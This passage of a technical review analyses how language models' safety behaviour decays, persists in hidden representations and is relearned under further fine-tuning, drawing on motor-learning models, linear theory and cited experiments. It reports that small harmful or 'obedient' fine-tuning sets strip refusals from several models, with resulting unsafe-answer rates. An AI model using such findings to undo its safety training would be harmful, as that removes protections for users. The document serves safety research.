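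In the motor model, the slow state eventually holds most of the adaptation because the fast state keeps decaying, which leaves an error for the slow state to correct. Without that decay, longer training never moves learning from the fast state to the slow one.

Plain gradient descent ($A = 1$) and uniform weight decay both belong to this case. In practice, decay is often not quite uniform. In their experiments on an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues applied it to weight matrices and embeddings but not to the gains of the normalisation layers. This creates two retention factors, but they differ by a few millionths at usual settings.

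### Separate errors without decay

In the next version, each part has its own target error, so neither part's progress affects the other, and nothing decays. This would describe two groups of harmful prompts that depend on different weights, with a safety score that averages over both. At each step, the fast part covers 0.3 of its remaining distance to the target and the slow part covers 0.02. Training runs towards +1 for 100 steps, then reverses towards −1.

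| Point in the schedule | Fast part | Slow part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 steps towards +1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| After 5 reversal steps | −0.66 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Then 5 relearning steps | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Or 5 steps with zero gradient | −0.66 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Beginner after 5 steps | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

After five reversal steps the average is about zero, as in an untrained model. Relearning brings it to 0.72 in five steps, whereas an untrained model needs 29. The model also shows interference, since five further reversal steps move the average by only 0.22, compared with 0.46 starting from an untrained model. But the average does not recover when the gradient is zero, because neither part changes. Uniform decay would not alter this, because it shrinks both parts by the same factor.

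Savings in this case come from averaging over the two groups of prompts. Behaviour had reversed on one group and had hardly changed on the other.

### Unequal retention

The motor model has a shared error, but its states decay at different rates. Suppose that reversal training has brought the output to zero, so that the fast state is exactly $-x_s$. After $n$ steps without error the output is

$$x(n) = x_s\,(A_s^{\,n} - A_f^{\,n}).$$

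The output is zero at every step if the two retention factors are equal. If the slow state retains more than the fast state, the output rises towards the behaviour learned in the first training, then fades. The model also produces savings, as its fit to the force-field data showed.

| Errors | Retention | Faster relearning | Return at zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Equal | No | No |
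| Separate | Equal | Yes | No |
| Shared | Unequal (motor model) | Yes | Yes |
| Separate | Unequal | Yes | Yes |

(The last row assumes that the part that learns faster also decays faster.) Savings alone can't establish the motor model, because separate errors produce savings without any decay. Spontaneous recovery can distinguish the motor model from separate errors without decay, but it is evidence of unequal retention and doesn't establish whether the parts share an error.

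The test works only if the gradient is zero. Suppose that, after the five reversal steps, someone trains the model on unrelated data that happen to push the fast part back towards zero and leave the slow part unchanged. The average then rises from 0.01 to 0.29 in five steps. This rise requires no decay, but it looks like spontaneous recovery because the data contained nothing about safety.

In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) found something similar in a simpler kind of model, knowledge-graph embeddings, which are tables of vectors used to rank possible facts about people, places and other entities. They deleted facts by editing the vectors and then trained on other true facts, as a user would when the graph grows. The deleted facts came back, although none of them was in the new data. The deletion had moved the vectors of certain entities, which made the model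 rank other true facts about those entities less accurately. Training that repaired these rankings also moved the vectors back. With one deletion method, a model regained about as much as the method had removed, after subtracting the gain of a control model that had never seen the deleted facts and received the same further training. A recovery experiment on safety behaviour would need a similar control.

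### What linear theory leaves behind

Research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, supplies a theory of these residues. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed a linear model with more weights than it needs, trained to convergence on one task after another. Many settings of the weights solve each task, and gradient descent finds the one closest to where it started. If $w^*$ is a setting that solves all the tasks, then

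$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*).$$

Here $P_t$ is the projection onto the null space of task $t$, the set of weight changes that don't affect that task's outputs. Training on the task determines the components of the weights that affect its outputs and leaves the rest unchanged, so the part of earlier learning that survives is the null-space residual.

A two-weight example shows how a test can miss such a residual. Let the margin be $\theta_1+\theta_2$, and let safety training move the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Fine-tuning on a benign task that depends only on $\theta_1$ and requires $\theta_1 = -1$ then moves the weights to (−1, 1). The margin is now 0, the same as in a model that never had safety training, although $\theta_2$ still has the value it learned in safety training.

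This residual would not speed up relearning on the original prompt, because both models have the same margin there, and so the same error, and their margins rise at the same rate. The residual helps only if the relearning data also include a prompt that depends more on $\theta_2$, where the first model is already partly right. More generally, with a fixed kernel and plain gradient descent, each step changes the outputs by an amount that depends only on the current errors on the training examples. Two checkpoints with the same outputs on every relearning example will therefore change in the same way, whatever their histories. Matching them only on an average safety score does not guarantee this.

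*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem in relearning individual facts. Models that had learned the facts before still started slightly ahead of the controls, so a faster gain might have reflected only the higher start. The paper measures this head start with separate test questions and estimates savings for facts where none was measurable. The estimate stayed positive in every fit, though the conclusion is limited to differences in behaviour that the tests could measure.

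Evron and colleagues' theory suits benign fine-tuning better than reversal training. It assumes that a single set of weights can solve every task, which is impossible if the second task demands the opposite answers to the same prompts. If we apply their update rule to such a reversal anyway, starting from zero weights and training to convergence, no residual from the first stage remains. This is because the first stage changes the weights only along directions that its prompts use, and the second stage overwrites all of them. In a linear model, a residual after reversal training therefore means that the reversal stopped early or used different prompts.

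The amount of forgetting depends on how two tasks overlap. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) extends this idea from linear regression to networks with a fixed kernel. In the linear model, Evron and colleagues find that forgetting after one pass through two tasks is worst when the tasks overlap partially, because unrelated tasks don't interfere with each other and nearly identical tasks are solved by almost the same weights.

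Real training also stops before convergence, so earlier changes can be partly lost instead of either lost or untouched. In the linearised model that Fazel and colleagues use, a direction with curvature $k$ keeps roughly $1/(1+\eta kT)$ of its earlier change after $T$ steps of further training, so sharply curved directions reverse quickly and flat ones hardly at all. This is close to the case of separate errors, but with a range of speeds instead of two. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) points out that in a deep network the earlier data may leave no null space at all. This objection is weaker when training stops early, because learning can persist for a long time in directions that later data affect only slightly.

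For language models, Huang and colleagues replace the null space of a task with changes that do not affect the safety score. A small change in the model's next-token probabilities has two components. One moves probability between safe and unsafe answers, which changes the score. The other redistributes probability among the safe answers or among the unsafe ones, which does not. For example, two models may have the same score because both refuse 60% of requests, but one nearly always uses the same sentence while the other refuses in many different ways. Further training can then affect them differently.

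Huang and colleagues looked for such residues in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They trained it on safe responses, reversed the training, and picked the checkpoint whose safe-answer rate was within half a percentage point of the starting rate. In one run, the log-probability per token of the original safe responses was −1.38 before safety training. At the matched checkpoints, it was −1.15 when safety training had lasted 128 steps and −1.04 when it had lasted 1,024. In the 1,024-step case, a typical token was about 40% more probable than at the start. The other two runs showed the same pattern.

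So a model with a baseline safety score can carry a clear trace of its training. It is less certain that the trace is safety behaviour, because another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the safe responses, while the reversal used unsafe responses from a different source. Some of the higher probability may reflect Qwen's phrasing, which the reversal did not specifically target. In the same experiment on film reviews, the trace was much smaller, about 0.14 at most.

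### When the kernel moves

This assumes that $K$, and therefore $B$, stays roughly constant. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove that a pull towards the starting weights helps keep $K$ roughly constant. With a pull of strength $\lambda$, their bound on how far the weights move never exceeds a constant divided by $\lambda$. Without the pull, the bound grows in proportion to training time. They assume squared loss and test the theory on LoRA. They note that conventional fine-tuning has no such pull and is not always close to linear. Too strong a pull also hurts performance on the new task.

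Huang and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that the relative pattern of the kernel stays stable, and they restrict it to fine-tuning on limited data. Luo and colleagues directly compared a full network with its linear approximation. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. At the lowest level, the linear version began to drop the missing rules at the same time as the full network. At the higher levels it was slower, so the full network must have adapted its internal features as well.

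The evidence that $B$ changes is more direct for safety behaviour. Guo and colleagues, whose models lost their refusals in 25 steps, found that safety training had flattened the safety-related curvature. Benign fine-tuning then concentrated it again in the feed-forward blocks of the late layers. A sensitivity estimated at the start of fine-tuning may therefore be wrong a few dozen steps later.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this movement is what breaks safety. In their theory, safety behaviour depends on a few sharply curved directions in weight space, and the gradient of a benign task is at first nearly perpendicular to them. With a constant kernel the task would do almost no harm. But the gradient turns as the weights move, and if the curvature of the benign loss links the two sets of directions, the path bends into the sensitive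 ones. The displacement there grows at least with the square of training time $t$. Safety loss grows with the square of the displacement, so

$$\text{safety loss} \gtrsim c\,t^4$$

early in training, where $c$ depends on the sharpness of the sensitive directions and the strength of the link. Safety loss here means the drop in the average log-probability of ideal responses.

The curve makes the theory testable because doubling the number of steps should multiply the early loss by 16, whereas a steady push in a fixed direction from the same optimum would multiply it by 4. The two-process model has constant sensitivities and can't produce such a delayed acceleration in the margin itself. But the theory assumes that the model starts out perfectly trained for safety, and its description of safety directions as sharp fits poorly with the flattening that Guo and colleagues measured.

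### Adam, momentum and noise

Hardly anyone fine-tunes with plain gradient descent. The usual optimiser, Adam, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Luo and colleagues note that every step then has a size of about $\eta$, whatever the gradient's size. This undermines reading $B$ as learning rate times curvature, because halving the error no longer halves the step. Fazel and colleagues leave Adam's scaling out of their formula. Huang and colleagues derive theirs for plain gradient descent but run their experiments with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately.

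Adam's scaling does not solve the problem of a shared error. Adam moves both weights by about the same amount, so their contributions to the margin grow in the ratio of the sensitivities $\phi_i$ instead of their squares. In the earlier example, this lowers the ratio between fast and slow from 15 to about 4, but the ratio is still constant and both parts still reach zero together.

Adam makes an error clamp harder to arrange. A gradient a thousand times smaller than usual still produces nearly full-sized steps once the running averages have adjusted, or immediately if the optimiser has just been reset. Training on data where the model makes almost no errors is therefore a poor substitute for a zero gradient.

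Momentum, the running average of the gradient, also retains the effect of past gradients. At the common setting of 0.9, a past gradient's contribution halves in about seven steps. If the gradient vanished right after reversal training, momentum would keep moving the weights in the unsafe direction, by up to nine more steps' worth. This is the opposite of spontaneous recovery and could hide a small recovery. In the running estimate of gradient size, a past gradient's contribution halves in about 700 steps at the usual setting of 0.999.

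These two averages store recent gradients rather than learned behaviour, so they don't correspond to the fast and slow states. They can still distort a comparison. If a new stage inherits the optimiser's state from a stage with large gradients, its first steps will be too small, which looks like interference. Luo and colleagues reset Adam's averages before fine-tuning. A savings experiment should reset them for both the relearning model and the model learning for the first time.

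Retention also depends on how weight decay is applied. AdamW applies it separately from the scaled gradient, so all the decayed weights have the same retention factor. If the decay is instead a penalty in the loss, Adam scales it too, and weights with large recent gradients decay more slowly. Retention then differs between weights, but in the opposite order to the motor model, where the fast learner forgets faster.

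Gradient noise can also cause forgetting without any decay. Each batch is a random sample, so part of every step is random. Under Adam, a steady gradient moves a weight about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, while random steps move it only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving a weight by 100 times the learning rate therefore takes 100 steps with a steady gradient and 10,000 with random steps. The random movement has no preferred direction, but it can still damage a behaviour that depends on precise weights. On a curve of safety scores, this damage could look like a retention factor slightly below 1. Changing the learning rate would help to identify noise as the cause, since the time to reach a given displacement varies with $1/\eta^2$ for noise and with $1/\eta$ for a steady gradient or weight decay.

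## How safety behaviour decays under further training

Luo and colleagues separated two kinds of forgetting by using the fact that a steady gradient and random noise respond differently to the learning rate. During fine-tuning, their models soon stopped producing a behaviour, but the internal representations that supported it lasted for orders of magnitude more steps. The experiments did not measure safety, and although the results closely resemble a fast and a slow process, the two time scales are not those of the motor model.

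### A grammar with half its rules removed

The main experiments use an artificial language in which every rule can be checked separately. A sequence starts from one symbol, which a rule expands into a pair of symbols. Other rules expand each of those into another pair, and after four rounds in total the sequence has 16 tokens. Every symbol has six alternative expansions, which work like synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so each sequence has exactly one derivation.

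Luo and colleagues trained transformers with 12.6 million parameters on this language for a million steps. For fine-tuning, they deleted three of the six expansion rules for every symbol and used sequences built from the rest. A sequence involves 15 rule choices, so only one in 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) of the previously valid sequences remained. The deleted rules never appear in the new data, much as refusals never appear in a typical benign dataset, but nothing in the data penalises them.

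To track behaviour, they had the model write sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule, which was about half the time at the start. To track representations, they swapped one rule in an input for a deleted synonym and compared the hidden states, the lists of numbers passed between the model's layers. If the model still represents both rules as expansions of the same symbol, the hidden states match. They also tested how well the model predicted the last token of a sequence when the preceding tokens followed deleted rules.

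The model almost stopped using deleted rules at every level, first the rules that produce tokens directly and last the rule at the top. Its hidden states hardly changed as this happened, and it still predicted well from contexts written with deleted rules, much as people can stop using a dialect word and still understand it. The hidden states for deleted rules drifted away from those of their synonyms only after orders of magnitude more steps. This drift occurred at about the same time at all the levels tested, and predictions from contexts written with deleted rules worsened with it.

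The fast phase itself has several speeds. If $k$ expansions of each symbol remain, the time to suppress the deleted rules at level $\ell$ grows roughly as

$$t_\ell \propto k^{\ell/2}.$$

With three expansions left, the top level takes about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the size of the first gradient, which is proportional to the difference between the old and new next-token probabilities. A rule high in the tree affects any single token only weakly, so deleting it changes these probabilities less. They note that the argument strictly holds only for the bottom level, and that why it also works higher up is still unexplained.

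### A steady push and a random walk

Under Adam, the time needed to move a weight a given distance scales as $1/\eta$ if the gradient is steady and as $1/\eta^2$ if it is noise, because noisy steps partly cancel.

Luo and colleagues compared learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. When they plotted the use of deleted rules against the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$, the three curves coincided. The curves for the hidden states coincided only when they multiplied the number of steps by $\eta^2$. Suppression therefore came about ten times sooner at the highest rate than at the lowest, and the loss of representations about a hundred times sooner. Late in training, the distance between the weights and their pretrained values grew as the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk. So the average gradient seems to remove deleted rules from the output but to have no consistent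 effect on their representations, which wear away because every batch is a random sample.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether continued suppression of tokens that don't occur causes the slow phase. Ordinary cross-entropy never stops lowering the probability of these tokens, which might eventually damage the representation. They changed the loss so that it ignores a token once its logit is more than 8 below the largest, which makes the token about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the hidden states changed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not the cause.

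This modified loss resembles an error clamp, and the deleted rules did not return under it. But the loss only pushes suppressed tokens down, and it does so whenever one drifts back within the margin, so the test could not have revealed a large recovery.

Two changes to the update rule affected the slow phase but not the fast one. With a strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights, the representations of the deleted rules survived runs of up to ten million steps. Weight decay destroyed them after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps when that was shorter than the time noise would have taken. In every case, the model stopped using the deleted rules as quickly as it had without these changes. Suppression takes only a small change in the weights, and the gradient maintains that change against the pull. Keeping a model close to its starting weights can therefore preserve its representations without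 preserving its behaviour.

A prompt didn't bring the deleted rules back either. Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence, in which about half of the rule choices were deleted rules, and let it write the rest. Within the part it wrote, nearly every choice was a kept rule. This counts against a simple form of context inference, in which evidence of the old language should restore the old behaviour, as the reminder trials did in people. Much later in fine-tuning, deleted rules became more common at the top level, where the two halves join, but this reflected further damage rather than recovery. The model could no longer interpret the first half, so it wrote a second half that didn't fit, and some of the combinations happened to match a deleted rule.

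### From the grammar to English and French

In a more natural test, Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on passages that switched randomly between English and French from sentence to sentence, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French long before step 100. To test whether it still processed French, they compared its hidden states for normal French sentences and for the same sentences with the words scrambled. These became much more alike only after about 100 steps, a sign that the model was losing the ability to encode the meaning of French sentences. After that point, relevant French context also no longer helped it predict French text.

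They found the same order of events after fine-tuning on French alone, and with Turkish in place of French, so the result is less likely to depend on how similar two languages are. But the gap between the two phases was narrower than in the grammar. They also varied the learning rate only in the grammar, so they did not test the noise explanation on natural language. When they fine-tuned two larger code models to use a single style of indentation or string formatting, the separation appeared only "in limited cases".

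The pattern may also be specific to fine-tuning that narrows the data. When Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones, the network had to learn new associations. Its prediction accuracy first fell to the level that the unchanged lower levels allowed, then improved in stages, as it had in pretraining. Reversal training is closer to this kind of replacement, whereas benign fine-tuning is closer to deleting rules.

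### Facts that survive while answers fail

The same dissociation appears in how models recall facts. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people with six facts each, such as a birthday and a university. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and then about 20,000 new people.

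Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout training, retrained each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half, whose answers did not appear in the training half. After retraining, accuracy was close to 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and still 96% for the checkpoint from the end of the stage.

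The contrast between the two curves is probably larger than it looks, because the drop to 10% is measured on only the first token of the answer, while the recovered accuracy requires the whole answer to be right. However, retraining on half of the old questions is a lot of retraining. The recovery shows that the facts survived, but it can't show how much of the learned way of answering questions did.

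Zheng and colleagues also tracked the model's weights. The first 150 steps moved them along nearly the same directions as the original training on questions, and along those directions the gradients of the old and new tasks opposed each other. Later steps moved the weights in different directions, especially in the lowest layers. This suggests that the model first lost its way of answering the old questions and only then learned about the new people. Accuracy on the old questions later rose again, to about 20%, although the training data contained no old questions. The new task also consists of answering questions, so this small rise may not be spontaneous recovery.

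Zheng and colleagues started from the finding that ten examples casting Llama-2-7B-Chat as an absolutely obedient assistant, repeated ten times, lowered its safe-answer rate on AdvBench from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then restored the rate to about 99%. They find it implausible that so few examples could erase training on more than 100,000. That argument is weak on its own, because with the usual loss even a single learning process falls much faster than it rises. The experiment with invented people is better evidence, because it tests directly for what remains of the earlier training.

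### Why these are not the two motor states

In the motor model, the output is the sum of the fast and slow states, so the slow state reappears as soon as the fast one fades. The language-model experiments instead distinguish an output from a representation it depends on. Zheng and colleagues write task performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task, but a product would fit their results better. Accuracy fell to 10% even though the model still had nearly all its knowledge, which under a sum should have preserved a good part of its accuracy.

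In a sum, the surviving part pushes the output back towards the old behaviour, whereas in a product it only limits how much of the behaviour can return. If the product is right, an intact representation of harmful requests is no reason to expect spontaneous recovery, because a model could keep that representation indefinitely and never refuse a harmful request unless something also restored the link from recognition to refusal.

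The slow time scales also have different causes. The slow motor state changes slowly because it takes in only a small fraction of each error, while the representation in the grammar does so because no consistent error acts on it. Varying the learning rate in a safety experiment would show which cause applies.

The grammar result applies to safety only by analogy, with refusing corresponding to using a rule and recognising harm to understanding it. The closest match to the motor model may lie within the fast phase. Deleted rules at different levels disappear from the output at different speeds, so a score averaged over levels would show a fast part and a slower part. This corresponds to a motor model in which each process learns from its own error, which can produce faster relearning but not spontaneous recovery.

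### What happens to refusal inside the model

For safety itself, the evidence on representations is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that refusal scores still rise through the layers of a fine-tuned model. They also ran the same harmful prompt through the Llama model before and after fine-tuning it on 100 benign examples, and copied the hidden state at the start of the response from the original, safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the lost refusal margin, and copying in the other direction made the safe model's margin negative.

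That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the network computes its output scores from the final layer's state. Copying this state should therefore transfer nearly the whole margin, whatever had gone wrong earlier. The weaker effect of transplants at earlier layers is more informative, and it fits a failure late in the network. But it might also have occurred because the later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's states for the rest of the prompt.

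Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked how fine-tuning changes a model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its hidden states for harmful and for harmless prompts. Strengthening this direction makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. Du and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models and a Qwen model on reasoning problems and general dialogue for ten epochs (passes through the data), and measured the angle between the refusal direction at each stage and the original one. The direction turned throughout training, most sharply in the first epoch, and drifted strongly in the deep layers of all three models.

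Even after the direction rotates, the model may still separate harmful from harmless prompts along a new one. Du and colleagues therefore added a penalty to keep the training examples' hidden states at their original positions along the old direction. A mild penalty reduced the drift and the unsafe answers without hurting performance on the new task. This is evidence that the drift contributes to unsafe answers, although the penalty may also hold back other changes.

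Harmful fine-tuning leaves even less of a gap between behaviour and representation. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and tracked a small set of refusal directions instead of one. As training went on, harmful prompts activated the original directions less. Asif and Amiri also re-estimated the directions from the fine-tuned model and found that they had moved. Both changes closely followed the rise in unsafe answers, which reached 69% to 75% on three benchmarks with LoRA. If refusal directions behaved like the grammar's representations, they should have stayed in place long after the behaviour had changed.

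The type of training may explain part of the conflict, since harmful examples directly oppose refusal, whereas the grammar experiment only left rules out. It also matters which representation one measures. The refusal direction is close to the decision to refuse, so it naturally moves when that decision changes. Understanding a deleted rule is more like recognising that a request is harmful, and another result from Asif and Amiri suggests that this recognition lasts longer. After the harmful fine-tuning, only 25% to 31% of the Llama model's responses were refusals, but its responses still scored about 0.89 out of 1 for awareness of the harm, so many apparently acknowledged the danger and helped anyway.

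### Rival shapes for the safety curve

Since a lasting representation does not show up in the output, only the course of the safety measure itself can reveal whether the output has one speed or two. The main candidates differ most clearly at the start of fine-tuning:

| Shape of the loss | Early loss after twice as many steps | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential | About 2 times as large | Slows steadily towards a plateau |
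| Sum of a fast and a slow exponential | About 2 times as large | Slows sharply, then continues at a low rate |
| Growth law from curvature | 16 times as large, or 4 times if the first gradient already affects safety | Not predicted |
| Threshold | Still close to zero | Sudden fall |

Exponentials follow from linear theory. If the network stays close to its linear approximation and the loss is quadratic, each direction in weight space approaches its new value at a constant relative speed, and the margin is

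$$m(t) = m_\infty + \sum_i c_i\, e^{-t/\tau_i}.$$

While the training target stays constant, the two-process model is the two-term case of a more general curve. That curve can have more than two speeds, and a network with many different curvatures should have many.

Results from Guo and colleagues are consistent with safety falling early and then levelling off. They fine-tuned all the weights of six models on 5,000 Alpaca examples, which took about 1,250 steps, and the unsafe rates afterwards were between 58% and 75%. For five of the six models, the rate was lower than after 25 steps on 100 examples. Part of that decline may reflect unusable answers that the judge counted as safe, because scores on the MMLU knowledge test had dropped to between 28% and 51%, and guessing gives 25%. With LoRA, however, the unsafe rate was higher with 5,000 examples than with 100 for all six models.

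Guo and colleagues distinguish an early collapse from a slower, cumulative erosion. The clearest examples of the two come from different training methods, so they aren't a fast and a slow exponential within one curve. A single exponential would also explain the plateau under full fine-tuning. The refusal direction turns sharply at first and then drifts more slowly, which also hints at two speeds, although Du and colleagues attribute the sharp start to the higher training loss at that stage. In any case, the speeds are probably not constant, since the linear approximation of the grammar network predicted the timing correctly only for the lowest level of rules.

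The growth law of Springer and colleagues predicts the opposite early shape, a loss that accelerates. It comes from expanding the path of the weights around the starting point $\theta^*$. If $g$ is the gradient of the benign task there and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, then after training time $t$

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 Hg + O(t^3).$$

The term $-t\,g$ gives the weights' initial movement, and $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2Hg$ curves their path into the safety-related directions, which produces the $t^4$ law.

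The initial push always has some component in the sensitive directions. If that component has size $\varepsilon$ and the bending has strength $\gamma$, the push dominates until about $t = 2\varepsilon/\gamma$. Safety loss therefore grows as $t^2$ at first and only later approaches $t^4$. If the task directly changes safety behaviour, growth may stay at $t^2$ throughout training.

The proof also has a gap. Its estimate of the safety loss leaves an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. At $t = 0.1$, for example, $t^3$ is ten times $t^4$. Unless this term can be shown to vanish or be very small, the proof doesn't establish fourth-power growth at the very beginning, where the law is meant to apply.

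The experiments by Springer and colleagues test parts of the theory but not the $t^4$ law, because they report one final harmfulness score per run and not a curve over time. They found that safety-related curvature is concentrated in a few directions, and measured how strongly each fine-tuning run moved the weights along them. When they trained all the weights, this overlap was larger for harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary data. The overlap did not distinguish a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety, and it did not clearly track harmfulness under LoRA.

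A threshold would explain why safety can seem stable and then collapse. The best evidence for one is the run in which Qwen3-8B's weights drifted for some time before the safety score fell steeply. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang and colleagues interpret this as a basin, a region around the safe model in which moderate changes do little harm. They also moved the weights in the direction that harmful training takes them, without any fine-tuning, and safety fell as the distance grew. This confirms that the direction matters, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning crosses a real boundary or the score just responds late.

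Averaging over prompts can produce the same late response. Suppose a model refuses whenever its log-odds margin is positive, and the margins on different harmful prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. If fine-tuning lowers every margin by 0.2 per step, the safe-answer rate is 98% after 10 steps, 50% after 20 and 2% after 30. The curve looks like a collapse followed by a plateau, even though every margin fell at a constant rate. With a wider spread of margins, the same drift would look gradual.

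A nearly unchanged harmfulness score is just as ambiguous. In a *Safety Offset Learning* experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 250 steps on 100 Alpaca examples, and its harmfulness score went from 1.01 to 1.00. Harmfulness rose only when they reworded the training requests so that the original model refused some of them (6% to 88%, depending on the version), and it rose more with the versions refused more often. The ordinary examples may have left the safety margins unchanged, or lowered them without bringing any to zero.

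## Faster relearning after apparent loss

A model can also retain learning that its score doesn't show, and savings, meaning faster relearning, can reveal it. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced this measure in 1885, after finding that he could relearn a list of syllables faster than he had first learned it, even when he could no longer recite it. Zhang and colleagues' repair with a single refusal was fast, but it would show savings only if an equally unsafe model without earlier safety training learned more slowly from the same example.

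### Safe, unsafe and safe again

Huang and colleagues made such a comparison by varying the amount of safety training before the loss. They first gave two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, a short warm-up on Alpaca. The first stage then trained the models on safe responses to 8,192 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The second trained them on the dataset's own unsafe responses, and the third repeated the first. The first stage lasted between 128 and 1,024 steps.

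The third stage started from a second-stage checkpoint whose safe-answer rate had returned to its value before any safety training. To find this checkpoint, Huang and colleagues tested the model every 128 steps, then at every step in the most promising stretch. All third-stage runs therefore began with about the same behaviour, but the models with a longer first stage became safe again faster. They call this the rehearsal priming effect. They also found it when they trained models to write positive or negative film reviews, and in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly.

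The results are learning curves averaged over three runs, without the number of steps saved, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other experiments. The starting points were matched to within half a percentage point, but a rate measured on 1,000 sampled answers can have a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the match is less exact than it sounds. For emergent misalignment, the test had only 44 prompts, and the tolerance of three points amounts to a single prompt. Errors of this size could make the comparison less precise, but they are unlikely to produce the same ordering of curves across several tasks and models.

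Weight decay was 0 in every run, so nothing could fade by itself as the fast state does in the motor model. The faster relearning must therefore come from how the models responded to the training data.

Even without decay, a slow component can produce savings if it learns from its own error. In the worked example with separate errors, five relearning steps bring the average to 0.72 when the first training lasts 100 steps. When it lasts only 10 steps, two reversal steps bring the average close to zero, and five relearning steps then bring it to 0.52, compared with 0.46 for a learner with no earlier training. Savings grow with the length of the first training, as they did in the language models.

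### How a trace speeds up relearning

Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to the trace they found in the models' log-probabilities. In the safety experiment, this trace grew with every doubling of the first stage from 128 to 1,024 steps. Their theory shows how such a trace can speed up relearning even though the score is unchanged.

In the simplest case, an answer is a single token and each token's logit responds only to its own error. If $S$ is the total probability of safe answers, one training step changes it by about

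$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\,(\pi^{+}-\pi^{-})\cdot(p-\pi).$$

Here $\pi$ lists the model's probabilities for all the answers, and $p$ lists their frequencies in the training data. The list $\pi^{+}$ gives the probabilities within the safe answers alone, and $\pi^{-}$ gives the probabilities within the unsafe answers alone.

Suppose there are ten safe and ten unsafe answers, $S$ is 0.5, and every training example contains the same refusal. A model without safety training spreads its probability evenly, so this refusal makes up 10% of its safe answers. In a model that has lost its earlier safety training, it makes up 60%. Although both models start with the same $S$, the first training step raises $S$ 4.6 times as much in the second model.

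The savings in this example depend on the wording. If the new training data contained one of the other nine refusals, the first step would slightly lower the second model's score, because it would take probability away from the dominant refusal. In a real network, similar refusals share weights, which should weaken this effect. Still, Huang and colleagues used the same set of responses in the first and third stages. Rewording the refusals in the third stage would show how much of the savings concerns safety rather than phrasing.

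The size of the trace predicts the speed of relearning poorly. For positive film reviews, the trace after 128 steps was about 85% as large as after 1,024 steps, yet relearning still became faster with a longer first stage. For emergent misalignment, one run had a smaller trace after 1,024 steps than after 128. Averaging over every token of a response may dilute the effect of the few tokens that decide whether it is safe, positive or misaligned.

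### Savings for single facts

A longer first stage also gives a model more practice with the prompts, the format and the style of the answers. Zhe Zhou's *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* separates this familiarity from the learned content more carefully, using invented facts instead of safety behaviour. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the 576 facts had the form "Myrorak's element is zoridium".

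Zhou swapped the facts' histories between training runs, so each fact served as its own comparison. In one history, the model read the fact itself. In the control history, it read about Myrorak and zoridium in separate sentences that never connected the two. All the models then trained on about 3,000 new facts without repeating the old ones. Finally, Zhou taught each target fact again with two new sentences, starting each time from the same checkpoint with a fresh optimiser.

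The measure was the log-odds of the correct answer against the seven other possible answers. On the 192 facts that Zhou set aside for the final test, the log-odds rose by 0.177 more for learned facts than for controls, averaged over measurements after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. This difference multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.19. The three runs gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. The advantage was greatest after about two steps and had nearly disappeared after 16, when both groups of facts were almost fully learned.

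In a third history, the model learned a wrong element for Myrorak. The average advantage over the control was −0.002, but it should have been positive if practice with the question were enough to speed up relearning. The wrong answer may have interfered with learning the right one and hidden a small benefit of practice, but the result still makes general familiarity an unlikely explanation for the savings.

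Earlier learning saved little training time. A never-seen fact took just under four steps to reach a probability of 90%, and a previously learned one took about 0.69 of a step less, a saving of 18%. Zhou treats this figure as secondary, because the never-seen facts were a separate set, and in one of the three runs its interval included zero.

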